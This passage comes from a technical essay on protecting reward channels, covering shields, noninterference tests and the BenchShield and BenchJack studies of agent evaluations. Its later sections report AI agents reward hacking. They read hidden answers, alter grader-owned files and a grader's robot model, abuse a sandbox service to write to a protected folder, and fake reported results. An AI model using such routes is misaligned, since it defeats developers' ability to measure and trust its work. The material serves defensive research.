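Like any shield, this one depends on a correct model, which here must include both the picture and the drying. Designers can lose such details when they simplify the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes dropping features that are irrelevant to the safety property, because a smaller model makes the shield easier to compute. The lens is irrelevant to a rule about the plant's health, so a model simplified for that rule would lack the lens if a designer later reused it to protect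 the reward.

The plant's shield depends only on whether a wet plant can dry out, not on how likely that is. A probabilistic shield could be too lenient. If a wet plant has a 3% chance of drying out at each step, covering the lens has a 3% chance of leading to the bad state within one step, about 6% within two and 26% within ten. A shield that allowed a 5% risk and checked only one step ahead would let the agent cover the lens.

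Sometimes the specifier needs the probabilities, for instance to compare how often glare corrupts the reward under different policies. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) defines a logic for such comparisons. Checking a model against formulas in this logic is undecidable in general, but the paper gives methods for proving and refuting some of them.

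Comparing pairs of states also requires that the reward depend only on the current state. Suppose every image arrives one step late. A plant that has just dried out still earns 1, while a plant that was already dry earns 0. Both are dry now, so the comparison would show a conflict even without tampering. The designer can add the plant's previous condition to the state and compare only states with the same current and previous conditions, or follow two full copies from the start and stop when the plants differ.

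Following two copies squares the number of states, but the designer does not need two copies when the reward depends only on the current state. The designer can instead group the states by the condition of the plant and check whether any group contains more than one reward. Even when two copies are needed, the squaring affects only the preparation, since the finished shield runs on a single copy.

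Even the preparation can be impractical for ordinary software. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) quotes Terauchi and Aiken, who found that automatic tools could not verify many realistic self-composed programs efficiently, or at all, and saw little hope of improvement. They attributed this to the symmetry and redundancy of the two copies of the program. Self-composition is better suited to hardware designs with finitely many states. Finkbeiner describes MCHyper, a tool that joins copies of a circuit to a monitor circuit that detects violations.

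Models with numbers, such as soil moisture in percent, can have infinitely many states. Rodríguez and colleagues extend shields to rules with numerical comparisons. They replace each comparison with a true-or-false proposition and add a formula that records how the propositions depend on one another. This helps enforce a rule such as "the reward is within five points of the moisture", but the designer still has to find out which states conflict.

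### Where the labels come from

The shield also needs information about the current state, which shouldn't come from a camera that the agent may have covered. The plant's shield blocks *cover* in every state, whether or not the plant is wet, so it needs only the agent's proposed actions and an assurance that the lens was clear at the start. If yesterday's picture still covers the lens, the run begins outside the winning region, and the shield cannot guarantee anything.

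A messier camera demands more. Suppose watering may splash the lens, and drops on the lens make any plant look wet. The agent has an extra action, *wipe*, which leaves the lens free of drops by the next step. The designer marks "dry, splashed" as bad as well. Solving the game again gives this shield, which still blocks *cover*:

| Plant | Lens | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| dry | clear | water, wipe, idle |
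| wet | clear | wipe, idle |
| wet | splashed | wipe |

Under this shield, the agent may water a dry plant, because the plant will be wet by the next step even if the lens is splashed. It must not water a wet plant, which could dry out during the same step and end up dry behind a splashed lens. After a splash, the agent must wipe the lens at once, which an access rule such as "never touch the camera" would forbid.

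This shield does need a reading of whether the plant is wet, since it allows watering only when the plant is dry. The camera can provide that reading if the shield makes the agent wipe the lens after every watering, whether or not water splashed on it. The lens is then clear each time the shield uses the camera. So a shield can take its labels from a corruptible sensor, as long as its own rule keeps that sensor accurate.

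The arrangement fails if something happens that the model doesn't include. Suppose a visitor hangs a picture of a wet plant in front of the camera. The shield would receive the label "wet" at every step and block every attempt to water, while the plant dried out and the agent collected full reward. A moisture probe in the soil would reveal the problem, if the agent couldn't tamper with it.

### Training the agent to comply

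Hsu and colleagues train policies to satisfy a HyperLTL formula without a shield. Their method, HypRL, turns the formula into a reward. It doesn't require the environment's transition probabilities, so it could be useful where nobody can write a model.

HypRL first replaces any "there is" in the formula with a function, a step logicians call Skolemization. In the wildfire task, the formula requires that for every path of the firefighter there is a suitable path for the medic. The function takes the firefighter's path and returns one for the medic, and it becomes part of what the system learns.

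HypRL then scores how well a group of runs satisfies the rest of the formula, using a number called robustness instead of true or false. For example, "the distance to the goal is less than 1" scores 1 minus the distance, so an agent three cells away scores −2. "And" takes the lower of two scores and "or" the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over all steps, and "eventually" the highest. At each step, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm receives the score of the runs so far as its reward. Hsu and colleagues wrote the scoring functions for their experiments by hand, following these rules.

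One experiment compares HypRL with a shield. Two agents have to reach their goals in a grid without colliding. The table gives averages over ten runs after 1,000 training episodes.

| Map | Steps with shield | Steps with HypRL | Collisions with neither | Collisions with shield | Collisions with HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 75.2 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
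| SUNY | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 33.5 | 23.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

HypRL's agents reached their goals in fewer steps on three of the four maps. On two of those maps, they also collided on average at least as often as agents trained with neither method, but the averages are too noisy to show that HypRL made collisions more likely. The shielded agents never collided. In the wildfire task, HypRL needed 144 steps to rescue the victims on the smallest grid, compared with 787 for the same algorithm with a hand-written reward.

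Hsu and colleagues prove that an optimal network yields policies with the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. But training may not find that network, and the highest possible probability may be well below 1, so the method gives no guarantee comparable to a shield's. It also offers no protection during training, when the agent is still trying things out, and it assumes that the agents can observe the full state.

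A further problem for a reward channel is that the two-trace condition stops applying once the plants differ. If HypRL trained a pair of policies on this condition, one could water its plant while the other left its plant dry. The formula would then be satisfied from the second entry on, and either agent could cover its lens without lowering the score. The score is itself a reward, and its channel includes whatever measures the wetness. An agent that could make one of the two wetness readings wrong at the start would satisfy the formula without doing anything to either plant.

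## Testing the channel when there is no model of it

A shield depends on a model, and for many reward channels nobody has a usable one. Sunlight makes a camera misread the plant at unpredictable moments, and no one can write down how a tired person grades photographs. A tester can still cover the lens and watch what happens to the reward. The conclusions the tester can draw depend on how they set up the comparison.

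### Comparing probabilities

Suppose glare makes a dry plant look wet in 5% of readings, so the camera fails the two-trace condition even if no agent ever touches it. Tschantz and colleagues handle random systems by comparing probabilities instead. For an input sequence *i*, let *Q*(*i*) be the probability distribution over the output sequences the system may produce, and let *Q*(*i*)|L be the distribution over their public parts. A system has probabilistic noninterference from high to low if, for all input sequences *i*₁ and *i*₂,

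*i*₁|L = *i*₂|L implies *Q*(*i*₁)|L = *Q*(*i*₂)|L.

To apply this to the plant, we treat the reward channel as a separate system, with the plant's wetness as the public input, the agent's actions as the secret input and the reward as the public output. The definition requires that, for any given history of wetness, every sequence of rewards has the same probability whatever the agent does. Glare alone doesn't violate this, but covering the lens does, because it raises the chance of a reward of 1 when the plant is dry from 5% to 100%.

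The comparison covers whole sequences, so it also detects changes that don't affect the average. If the agent could bunch the misreadings so that one dry day in twenty earned full reward and the others earned nothing, the average would still be 5%, but the distribution over sequences would change.

Probabilistic noninterference can still miss a fault that an agent can exploit, because it compares only input sequences that are fixed in advance. Suppose the status light on the faulty camera described earlier comes on half the time, independently at each step, so that the rewards for a dry plant look like fair coin flips. Pressing the button reverses the rewards but leaves their distribution unchanged, so the camera satisfies the definition. An agent can nevertheless exploit the camera by watching the light to decide when to press the button. A tester who knows about the light should therefore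 compare strategies as well as fixed input sequences.

### Holding the plant fixed

Tschantz and colleagues connect their definition to causation as Judea Pearl formalised it. Pearl's structural equation models contain two kinds of variables. Some are random and come from outside the model, like the weather, and each of the others has an equation that computes it from other variables. For the plant, the equations are roughly:

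- *covered* at the next step := *covered* now, or the agent covers the lens now
- *wet* at the next step := a function of *wet* now, the agent's action and the weather
- *reward* := 1 if *wet*, *covered* or *glare*, and 0 otherwise

Intervening on a variable *X* means deleting its equation and setting *X* to a constant *x*. The resulting model is called *M*[*X* := *x*]. *X* has an effect on *Y* given *Z* := *z* if *Y* has different distributions in *M*[*X* := *x*₁][*Z* := *z*] and *M*[*X* := *x*₂][*Z* := *z*] for some values *x*₁ and *x*₂.

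Theorem 3 in their paper states that a system has probabilistic interference exactly when the high inputs affect the low outputs for some fixed sequence of low inputs. The proof translates the system into a structural equation model with a variable for every input, output and internal state at every step. In this model, setting all the inputs by intervention gives the same distribution over outputs as feeding those inputs to the system.

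To make precise the claim that the reward would have been the same without the agent's interference, we can change the agent's actions, force the plant through the same history, and check whether the distribution of rewards changes. Forcing the plant's history removes the equation for *wet*, so the agent's actions can no longer affect the reward through the plant. Any remaining effect must go through the camera or another part of the channel.

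The claim is still about probabilities, not about whether a particular reward of 1 would have been 0 if the agent had acted differently. With the faulty camera, pressing the button changes the reward every time but doesn't change the probability of each reward.

Forcing the plant to stay dry is different from searching the records for runs in which it happened to be dry. Suppose half of all days are sunny. On a sunny day, the sun dries the soil before the next reading even if the agent waters it, and glare makes the plant look wet. On a cloudy day, there is no glare, and the plant is wet only if the agent waters it.

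| Agent | Sunny day | Cloudy day |
|---|---|---|
| waters | dry, reward 1 | wet, reward 1 |
| idles | dry, reward 1 | dry, reward 0 |

Watering doesn't affect the camera here. But if the tester selects the runs with a dry plant, those where the agent watered always earn 1, while those where it idled earn 1 half the time. Watering looks like tampering because a watered plant can be dry only on a sunny day. If the tester instead keeps the plant dry by catching the water in a tray, the difference disappears, because both groups earn 1 on sunny days and 0 on cloudy days.

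Selection also can't supply a comparison run that the agent never produces, whereas a tester who intervenes can create it.

### No reset, no certainty

Tschantz and colleagues developed their method to study how Google used information about visitors to choose advertisements. They could send inputs to the system and observe some of its outputs, but they couldn't read its code, see its internal state or return it to an earlier state. They prove that no analysis can give a certain answer in this situation, even if the system is deterministic and the analyst can see every input and output.

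Theorem 1 concerns any series of observations that leads an analysis to report interference. A second system could play back the same outputs in the same order whatever inputs it receives. This second system has no interference, but the analysis receives the same observations from it and so wrongly reports interference.

In the plant example, a tester might leave the lens clear on Monday and Wednesday and cover it on Tuesday and Thursday, with the plant dry throughout. The rewards are 0, 1, 0, 1. A camera that alternated between 0 and 1 regardless of what was in front of it would have produced the same record.

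Theorem 2 concerns reports that there is no interference. Here the imagined system behaves exactly like the tested one on the inputs the analyst tried, but produces a different output if the first secret input is different. It therefore has interference that the analysis does not detect. The construction needs only two possible secret inputs and two possible public outputs. If a tester tried only a sheet of green paper, one such system would be a camera that ignores the paper but responds to a picture of a wet plant.

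The theorems rule out certainty about the channel, but experiments can still provide evidence. An alternating camera is possible but unlikely, and a careful experiment can quantify how unlikely that coincidence is.

A simulator or software sandbox that can be reset avoids part of the problem. The tester saves the state with a dry plant, lets the agent idle and records the reward, then restores the state and covers the lens. If the simulator is deterministic and the plant stays dry in both runs, a single difference in reward proves interference. The playback system is no longer a counterexample, because the reset would restart its recording and both runs would get the same rewards. If the simulator draws random numbers from a stored seed, the tester can reuse the seed to give both runs the same glare. This also exposes the faulty camera, since the light is in the same state in both runs and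 the button visibly changes the reward.

The reset has to include everything that can affect the reward. For example, a score cached outside the sandbox could make the second run differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the lens. Resetting also doesn't help with Theorem 2 unless the tester can try every possible input sequence.

### Ten episodes and a lottery

With a real camera, the tester can't restore the exact state of the sunlight, but can run several episodes and assign the tampering at random. Suppose the tester runs ten episodes of equal length, keeps the plant dry in all of them, and covers the lens with a picture of a wet plant in five chosen by lottery. The final reward is 1 in all five covered episodes and 0 in the other five.

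A permutation test measures how surprising this result would be if covering the lens had no effect. The tester first chooses a test statistic, here the average reward of the covered episodes minus that of the clear ones. Its observed value is 1. If covering the lens has no effect, each episode would have earned the same reward in either group, so the tester can calculate the statistic for every other way the lottery could have turned out. There are 252 ways to choose five episodes out of ten, and only the actual one gives a value as high as 1. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect, is therefore 1/252, or about 0.004.

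The same calculation works when the results are less tidy:

| Covered episodes earning 1 | Clear episodes earning 1 | Choices at least as extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 252 | 0.004 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 252 | 0.024 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 26 of 252 | 0.103 |

The lottery makes a playback camera unlikely to match the tester's assignment. A camera that produced a fixed sequence of five 1s and five 0s would match only if the lottery picked the five episodes with a 1, which has a chance of 1 in 252. Without a lottery, the tester can't calculate this chance. If the tester ran all the clear episodes in the morning and all the covered ones in the afternoon, the afternoon sun could explain the result.

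The two groups must also differ only in the tampering. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which the scientist handles the treated mice more than the others, so the handling might harm them rather than the drug. Similarly, taping a picture to a camera can knock the camera out of position. The tester could tape a transparent sheet to the lens in the clear episodes, so that only the picture differs.

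Steps in the same episode share the same light and the same lens, so they aren't independent, and ten episodes of 1,000 steps don't provide 10,000 separate observations. Tschantz and colleagues show that treating dependent observations as independent can produce many false positives. In their main experiment, they ran ten browsers at a time, had five of them visit websites about cars, and compared the advertisements that all ten received afterwards. They then repeated the experiment without any visits to car websites, so there was no effect to find. A chi-squared test that treated each advertisement as independent found 12 significant differences, while each of the permutation tests, which treated each browser as one unit, found one.

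The choice of statistic also matters. Counting the advertisements that mentioned cars gave a significant result in 18 of the main experiment's 20 rounds, while counting only the browsers that were shown any such advertisement gave a significant result in none. For the plant, the average reward is a good statistic for detecting a picture taped to the lens, but it would miss an agent that bunched the camera's misreadings together. The tester should choose the statistic before the experiment, perhaps after a pilot study, because trying several and reporting the best one makes a false alarm more likely.

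### When the test finds nothing

If the covered and clear episodes earn similar rewards, the tester has not shown that the channel is safe. A permutation test assumes no interference and can only provide evidence against that assumption. Tschantz and colleagues note that showing noninterference by experiment would mean checking every statistic for every input sequence. They suggest that a tester would instead have to build a theory of how the system works and prove noninterference within it, which again requires a model.

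Small experiments can also miss tampering that works only sometimes. Suppose there is no glare and a picture fools the camera in 20% of episodes. The chance that it fools the camera in none of the five covered episodes is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Without a model of the channel, a tester can gather more evidence by running more episodes. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019) describes sampling methods for checking requirements that compare runs, including whether two black-box systems are statistically identical. The methods use Clopper–Pearson significance levels, which are calculated exactly from the binomial distribution. By the same kind of calculation, if a picture fools the camera in none of 100 independent episodes, the tester can be 95% confident that it works less than 3% of the time. This result applies only to that picture under those conditions,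 not to a different picture or an edited configuration file.

Some effects take time to appear. In another of the browser experiments, Google inferred a visitor's gender only after about 30 hours of browsing. A camera that recalibrates itself overnight could also respond to a picture after a delay, and an experiment with one-hour episodes would miss the response.

The agent may also search much more thoroughly than the tester for ways to tamper with the channel. It can try millions of action sequences during training, and the reward reinforces any that work. If a tester tries a few planned tricks and none works, that is therefore only weak evidence about what a trained agent will find. If any of them works, that is good evidence that the channel needs fixing.

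### Constructing the missing runs

A tester can check runs as the agent produces them, rather than in a separate experiment, and supply the comparisons the agent leaves out. Chalupa and colleagues' generators, which construct traces to compare with the observed ones, can work this way. The researchers measured in experiments how much difference this makes.

In one of them, a simulated robot with a secret target moves around a 10 × 10 grid. An observer sees which area the robot is in but not its exact cell. The requirement is observational determinism, which means that any two runs with the same public instructions must pass through the same areas. A monitor that compared only observed runs sometimes needed hundreds of them to find a violation. Often it had found none when it stopped at 2,048 runs, because no two of them together violated the requirement. With a generator that sampled further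 runs with the same public instructions, the monitor typically found a violation after one or two observed runs.

For a reward channel, the generator could take each training episode, force a simulated plant through the same history, and vary the agent's other actions. Any difference in reward between runs with the same glare is a violation, provided the simulator produces only runs the real channel could produce. If the simulator samples only some of the possible actions, the absence of an alarm proves no more than a null result.

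For grading code, the generator can be simpler. Chalupa and colleagues point to secure multi-execution, a security technique that runs a second copy of a program with default values in place of the secret inputs. One version compares the public outputs of the two copies. A tester could run a second copy of the grader with the same plant history but default values in place of everything else the agent can write to. If the two rewards differ, something other than the plant has influenced one of them. The test needs a record of the plant's history that the agent can't alter.

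Generators can also correct false alarms for requirements that mix "for all" and "there is". Chalupa and colleagues tested generalized noninterference on 30 small programs. A monitor that used only observed runs reported violations in several programs because the required third run hadn't occurred yet. A generator then found that run through symbolic execution, which explores a program's paths with symbols in place of concrete inputs, and the monitor withdrew the alarm. Symbolic execution requires access to the code, so this method would work for a grading script but not for a human grader.

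### Exact answers from a model with probabilities

Sometimes a tester can estimate enough probabilities to build a Markov decision process. Logics for probabilistic hyperproperties can then express comparisons between runs as formulas, and algorithms can check some of these formulas for every policy, including policies that no experiment has tried.

*HyperPCTL* (2018) introduced such a logic for Markov chains, which have no choice of actions and so can represent only an agent with a fixed policy. Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, extended it to Markov decision processes. A formula can now begin with "for all schedulers σ", where a scheduler is what reinforcement learning calls a policy, and then name several starting states. One of their security examples adapts easily to a model in which the plant always stays dry:

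∀σ ∀*s* ∀*s*′: (*covered*(*s*) ⊕ *covered*(*s*′)) ⇒ P(F *r*(*s*) = 1) = P(F *r*(*s*′) = 1)

The symbol ⊕ means that exactly one of the two holds. The formula requires that, under any policy, the probability of ever earning a reward of 1 is the same whether the lens is covered or clear at the start.

This is too weak for a camera with glare. With a 5% chance of a misreading at each step, even a clear camera will eventually give a reward of 1, so both probabilities are 1 and the formula holds. Ábrahám and colleagues also give a stronger version, which compares the probabilities of the next output at every step. For an agent that only idles, the probability that the next reward is 1 is 5% with a clear lens and 100% with a covered one, so the stronger version detects the problem.

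No algorithm can check every HyperPCTL formula on every Markov decision process. The problem becomes decidable if the formula covers only policies that have no memory and make no random choices, because a finite model has finitely many of these. For formulas with a single "for all schedulers", this restricted problem is coNP-complete in the number of states, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The restriction could matter for tampering, because an agent with memory might wait ten steps before covering the lens, and a check of memoryless policies would leave out that behavior. The methods of Dimitrova and colleagues include policies with memory, but only for some formulas in their logic.

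*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) identifies a class of comparisons that are often much easier to check, even for policies with memory and random choices. These compare the probabilities of reaching certain states, possibly from different starting points or under different policies, and allow a margin of error ε. In one example, a biased coin is used to simulate a fair one, and the bias may vary between 59% and 61% from flip to flip. The two simulated outcomes should be equally likely. The algorithm gives one outcome a value of +1 and the other −1, then computes the highest and lowest expected values that any policy can achieve. If both are within ε of zero, the requirement holds. Exact equality fails here, but equality within 0.1 holds.

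A tester could use the same approach for a plant whose agent receives one reward at the end of each episode. The tester would check whether, for every policy, the chance of a final reward of 1 differs by at most two percentage points between a clear and a covered start. The algorithm's running time is exponential only in the number of different target sets, and this check has only one, "the final reward is 1".

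The comparison is harder when the agent receives a reward at every step. Gerlach and colleagues exclude from their class requirements that two runs agree at every time step, because checking them needs self-composition even for a fixed policy. The tester could check one chosen step in the easier way, but an agent might then tamper at the others.

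## Single-run checks in use: the BenchShield system for agent evaluations

Comparing runs requires a second run, a reset or a model, and developers who grade thousands of AI agents often don't make the comparison. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes perhaps the closest working attempt to protect a reward channel with rules about single runs.

BenchShield guards evaluations of language-model agents. In these evaluations, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run commands and edit files. A grader, usually a set of automated tests, then scores the work the agent submits. The reward channel consists of the grader and everything it reads. Developers also train agents this way, with the score as the reward.

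### Graders within reach of the agent

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that many evaluations protect the reward channel poorly. Its tool, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to look for ways to score without doing the task. It maps how a benchmark computes its score, scans for eight classes of flaw, and then writes an exploit to show that the flaws can change the score. Typical flaws are answers stored where the agent being tested can read them and a grader that shares that agent's environment. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

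The researchers then had another coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds brought the share on those four below 10%. Patching worked badly where the agent and the grader ran in the same environment. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign, because patching the code cannot restore the boundary between agent and grader.

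### Six rules about one run

BenchShield makes that boundary explicit. It divides every evaluation into six phases: setup, the agent's work, the handoff of the submission, grading, collection of the score, and release of logs and feedback. It then describes a run as a sequence of events, such as "the agent changes this file" or "the score comes from this source", and leaves out most details of what happens inside the computer.

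Zheng and colleagues worked backwards from reported failures to six structural rules, I1 to I6. Each has a rough counterpart in the plant example.

| Rule | Requirement | For the plant |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | the agent never sees protected material | the agent cannot read the inspector's notes |
| I2 | the agent never controls anything the grader owns | nobody covers the lens or edits the grading code |
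| I3 | the agent's work reaches the grader only as a declared submission | the camera sees the plant and no picture on a stand |
| I4 | the score comes from the trusted grader | the reward does not come from a file the agent can write |
| I5 | a failure never counts as a success | a blank image does not earn 1 |
| I6 | nothing leaks out through feedback or carries over between runs | yesterday's picture no longer hangs in front of the lens |

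All six are safety properties of single traces. I2, for example, has the form G ¬(*the agent changes something the grader owns*), and the first such change completes a bad prefix. I6 refers to other runs, but it needs only a longer trace that includes yesterday's run, the reset and today's run.

These rules cover much more than "never touch the camera", because they apply to every step between the agent's work and the score. They come close to the channel control that Rushby wanted for his encryption device, since they let the agent influence the grader only through the submission. If the rules hold and the record is complete, the score depends only on the submission and on material the agent cannot change. Two runs with the same submission then earn the same score, apart from any randomness in the grader. So I1–I6 imply a two-trace condition with the submission as the true state, just as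 Schneider's stricter single-run policies imply independence.

Zheng and colleagues wrote the lifecycle in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and steps. A program called TLC explores every state the finite model can reach and checks that safe configurations never break a rule and that unsafe ones produce a counterexample. It also checks that an honest route to a score remains, since an evaluation that nobody could pass would obey every rule. TLC examines only one copy of the lifecycle, so this is not the self-composition that Clarkson and colleagues use to check noninterference.

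Like a shield's proof, TLC's result holds only for the model. BenchShield also relies on the operating system and sandbox software to report the real permissions correctly.

BenchShield also needs a record of who owns what in each task. It infers most of this from the task's files and settings, and the task's author can supply the rest. In one task, the agent must decide which entries in messy billing data belong to the same customer (entity resolution). The agent may read the billing records, the correct answers belong to the grader, and a single output file is the declared submission. Recording ownership this way is the state labelling described earlier, and it has the same weakness.

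### Following influence without a second run

BenchShield uses taint analysis, a common technique in software security, to look for forbidden routes to the score. *Scalable and Cost-effective Data Flow Analysis for Distributed Software* (2023) describes the form of taint analysis that is done while a program runs. It needs only one run, in which it tags data from chosen sources, passes the tags along as the program uses the data, and checks for tags wherever the data could do harm.

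BenchShield first applies the idea to a graph of the task's files and components, before any agent runs. It labels the agent's control, protected information, failures, and leftovers from earlier runs, then follows these labels through the phases of the lifecycle. If the label for the agent's control reaches the grader's configuration, BenchShield reports a route that breaks I2.

A tag shows that influence is possible. It does not show that the reward would have been different without it, so taint analysis can raise false alarms. It can also miss real influence. According to *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019), taint analysis tracks explicit flows, where a program copies tagged data or computes with it, and ignores the effect of data on which branch the program takes. The plant's grading code could look like this:

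if the image looks wet, then *reward* := 1, else *reward* := 0

The image completely determines the reward, but the reward values 0 and 1 are both constants in trusted code. An analysis that tracks only explicit flows would therefore fail to detect that a picture placed over the lens influences the reward.

Chaudhuri, Naldurg and Rajamani (2008), in *A Type System for Data-Flow Integrity on Windows Vista*, discuss a program with the same structure, which their integrity property allows. The property covers only explicit flows, so it is a safety property and is weaker than noninterference. They chose this restriction because an operating system is full of implicit flows, and enforcing noninterference there would be very difficult.

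Tagging the values a program assigns inside a branch helps only when the branch runs. Suppose the reward starts at 1 and the code lowers it to 0 if the image looks dry. With the picture in place, the code never lowers the reward, so this run contains no assignment inside the branch to tag. The JavaScript study calls this a hidden implicit flow, and *Finding Tizen security bugs through whole-system static analysis* (2015) notes that purely dynamic techniques cannot detect certain implicit flows. The image still influences the reward, because the code would have lowered it for a dry-looking image, but that assignment would occur only in a different run.

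BenchShield avoids much of this trouble because its graph connects whole files and components. A file that the agent can write carries the agent's label into the grader, however the grader's code uses that file. The drawback is that BenchShield will also report routes that no agent could exploit.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) accept similar limits for the opposite problem, protecting an agent from malicious text in the emails and web pages it reads. They show that this kind of label tracking can enforce safety properties and prevent explicit leaks. With suitable policies, that was enough for their system, FIDES, to stop every attack in their benchmark.

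### How much BenchShield detects

Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on past runs. They started with more than 31,000 public runs from three benchmarks and kept 456 with complete files. Three annotators reviewed each of these and found reward hacking in 314 (69%).

That figure is weak evidence of how often agents cheat, because the researchers selected the runs, some of the exploits were elicited on purpose, and the labels include failed attempts. In most cases the original records did not show whether an attempt had affected the score. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) cites a rate over all runs of one benchmark, SWE-Marathon, whose developers found that agents had bypassed the grader in 10.2% of runs.

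The collection is more informative about how exploits unfold. The median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through a run, usually after legitimate work, so a check of the starting state would not catch it. Many exploits had several steps. Most often, the agent took control of something the grader owned, and the grader then read its score from there or treated a failure as a success.

The first test checked whether BenchShield could find these exploits using only the task's files. Full-chain recall is the share of known exploits for which a tool found every step.

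| Benchmark | BenchShield, five audits combined | BenchShield, average audit | BenchJack, five audits combined | BenchJack, average audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 88% | 73% | 25% | 25% |
| ClawsBench | 100% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 77% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

The 77–100% range reported for BenchShield comes from combining five audits, so a user who runs only one should expect a lower figure. Finding every type of step is also easier than finding the actual channel. For 43–78% of steps, BenchShield identified the channel the agent had used, compared with 16–56% for BenchJack.

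The comparison probably favours BenchShield somewhat, because Zheng and colleagues ran BenchJack without its exploit-writing stage and translated its findings into BenchShield's categories. The two teams overlap, though, so Zheng's team at least knew BenchJack well. ClawsBench adds little evidence because its twelve tasks are variants of one environment. The comparison also uses recall, which does not count false alarms.

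A task with an open route can still have honest runs, so BenchShield also judges each run from records that the surrounding infrastructure keeps. It gives one of four verdicts:

- *Checked*: the run and the task pass all the checks that apply.
- *VectorExposed*: the task has an open route, but nothing shows that the agent used it.
- *AgentViolation*: the agent tried or used a forbidden route.
- *Inconclusive*: the evidence is missing or contradictory.

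The researchers tested this on 144 cases: 34 honest runs of safe tasks, 50 honest runs of vulnerable tasks and 60 exploits. BenchShield reached a verdict in 126 cases (87.5%) and was right in 121 of those, for a reported accuracy of 96%. Counting every *Inconclusive* as a failure would lower the accuracy to 84%. No exploit received *Checked*, but BenchShield wrongly flagged three honest agents.

These cases were fairly clear-cut, because the exploits were replays of known ones and the honest runs either used the reference solution or gave the agent hints from it. An agent that invents a new exploit would be a harder test.

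For comparison, a language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the score was right 36% of the time. Reversing its yes-or-no answers would have made it right 64% of the time. Its low accuracy suggests that transcripts alone are a poor basis for judgment, but such a weak baseline is not a good measure of how much the extra records help.

One agent found that the service managing its sandbox accepted commands from inside the sandbox, and it used the service to write to a protected folder. Nothing in the task's files mentioned the service, because it belonged to the evaluation platform. The score stayed at 0, but every task on the same platform has the same vulnerability.

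### What isolation removes

Some routes can be closed in advance. Zheng and colleagues worked out how many of the vulnerable tasks in their collection each of six common sandbox measures would have protected on its own.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| grade in a separate environment | removes 82–95% of exposed tasks on I1–I4 |
| hide the grader's files until grading | achieves most of the same effect on I1 |
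| make task files read-only | removes about a third on I2 |
| run the agent without administrator rights | removes roughly half on I1 and I2 |
| restrict low-level system operations | removes 2% |
| block network access | removes 2% |

A separate grading environment is clearly the most worthwhile measure, because it needs no language model and was the only measure that made any difference on I6. The figure for blocking the network is low because most exploits in the collection were local.

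None of the measures changed I5. If a grader treats a crash as a pass, it will do so in any environment.

In the TLA+ model, separate grading blocks I1, I3 and I4 completely, but some real exploits remained in the data. Agents had found answers on the public web or in a mailbox that the task told them to use, and the model treats such places as harmless. The model also treats a submission as a single object, so it cannot represent an attack hidden inside one.

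### Two accepted runs with the same score

Two runs of the entity-resolution task each earned a reward of 1. In one, the agent wrote a program that worked out the matches from the billing records. In the other, the agent found the correct answers in a public copy of the benchmark and converted them to the required format.

The grader cannot distinguish these runs, because a correct file looks the same however the agent produced it. A record of provenance, which shows where the file's contents came from, can distinguish them, because only one agent downloaded the answers. I1, a rule about single runs, accepts the honest run and rejects the copied one.

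The two runs do not violate the two-trace condition. If the true state is the quality of the submitted file, both runs have the same true state and the same reward, as the condition requires. If the true state is whether the agent solved the problem, the true states differ and the condition places no requirement on their rewards. The copied run does violate the accuracy condition, because the designer would have given it a reward of 0.

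A tester could also expose the copying with a different comparison, by changing a few answers in the public copy and checking whether the submission changes with them. This tests noninterference from the hidden answers to the file. But the tester would need control of that copy and probably several runs, whereas the download record already exists.

Zheng and colleagues use a seventh heading, I7, for the underlying question of whether the accepted result means what the benchmark's designer intended. They do not treat I7 as a rule that the infrastructure can enforce, and no isolation measure changed it. BenchShield sends the relevant evidence to language models that act as auditors. The auditors' labels can affect the verdict but cannot alter the record of what happened.

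I7 mostly marks a gap in meaning, because someone has to decide which ways of producing the file count as solving the task. Comparing more runs doesn't settle that, so I7 isn't evidence that reward integrity needs a hyperproperty.

In another task, the agent had to write a program that marks mathematics answers and then report how well a specified language model did. The submitted program looked up the expected verdicts instead of working them out, and the reported results did not come from the language model. The agent had written only the files it was supposed to write, so its actions broke none of the six rules. An auditor caught the problem by reading the files.

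A robotics task is less clear-cut. The agent had to submit a program that generates movements for a simulated walking robot. When the grader ran it, the program also altered the grader's copy of the robot so that almost any movement would pass. The agent never touched that copy during its run. A complete event record would show the grader making the change, so a rule about what the agent changes would not apply. Here too an auditor identified the exploit, from the submission and its edit history.

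A comparison would have worked well in the robot case. The tester could grade the same movements against a fresh copy of the robot. If the score changes, something other than the movements influenced it, and nobody has to decide whether the agent or the grader was acting. So at least one case that BenchShield leaves to I7 is an ordinary failure of independence.

Zheng and colleagues mention noninterference among their limitations. In evaluations where several agents play different roles, BenchShield treats them all as one untrusted agent unless the task's settings separate them, and they write, "Role-private noninterference remains outside the checked claim." Role-private noninterference presumably means that one role's private information should not affect what another role sees. This is a requirement on pairs of runs, but it concerns secrets between agents, not whether a single agent's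 score is genuine.

### Graders in training

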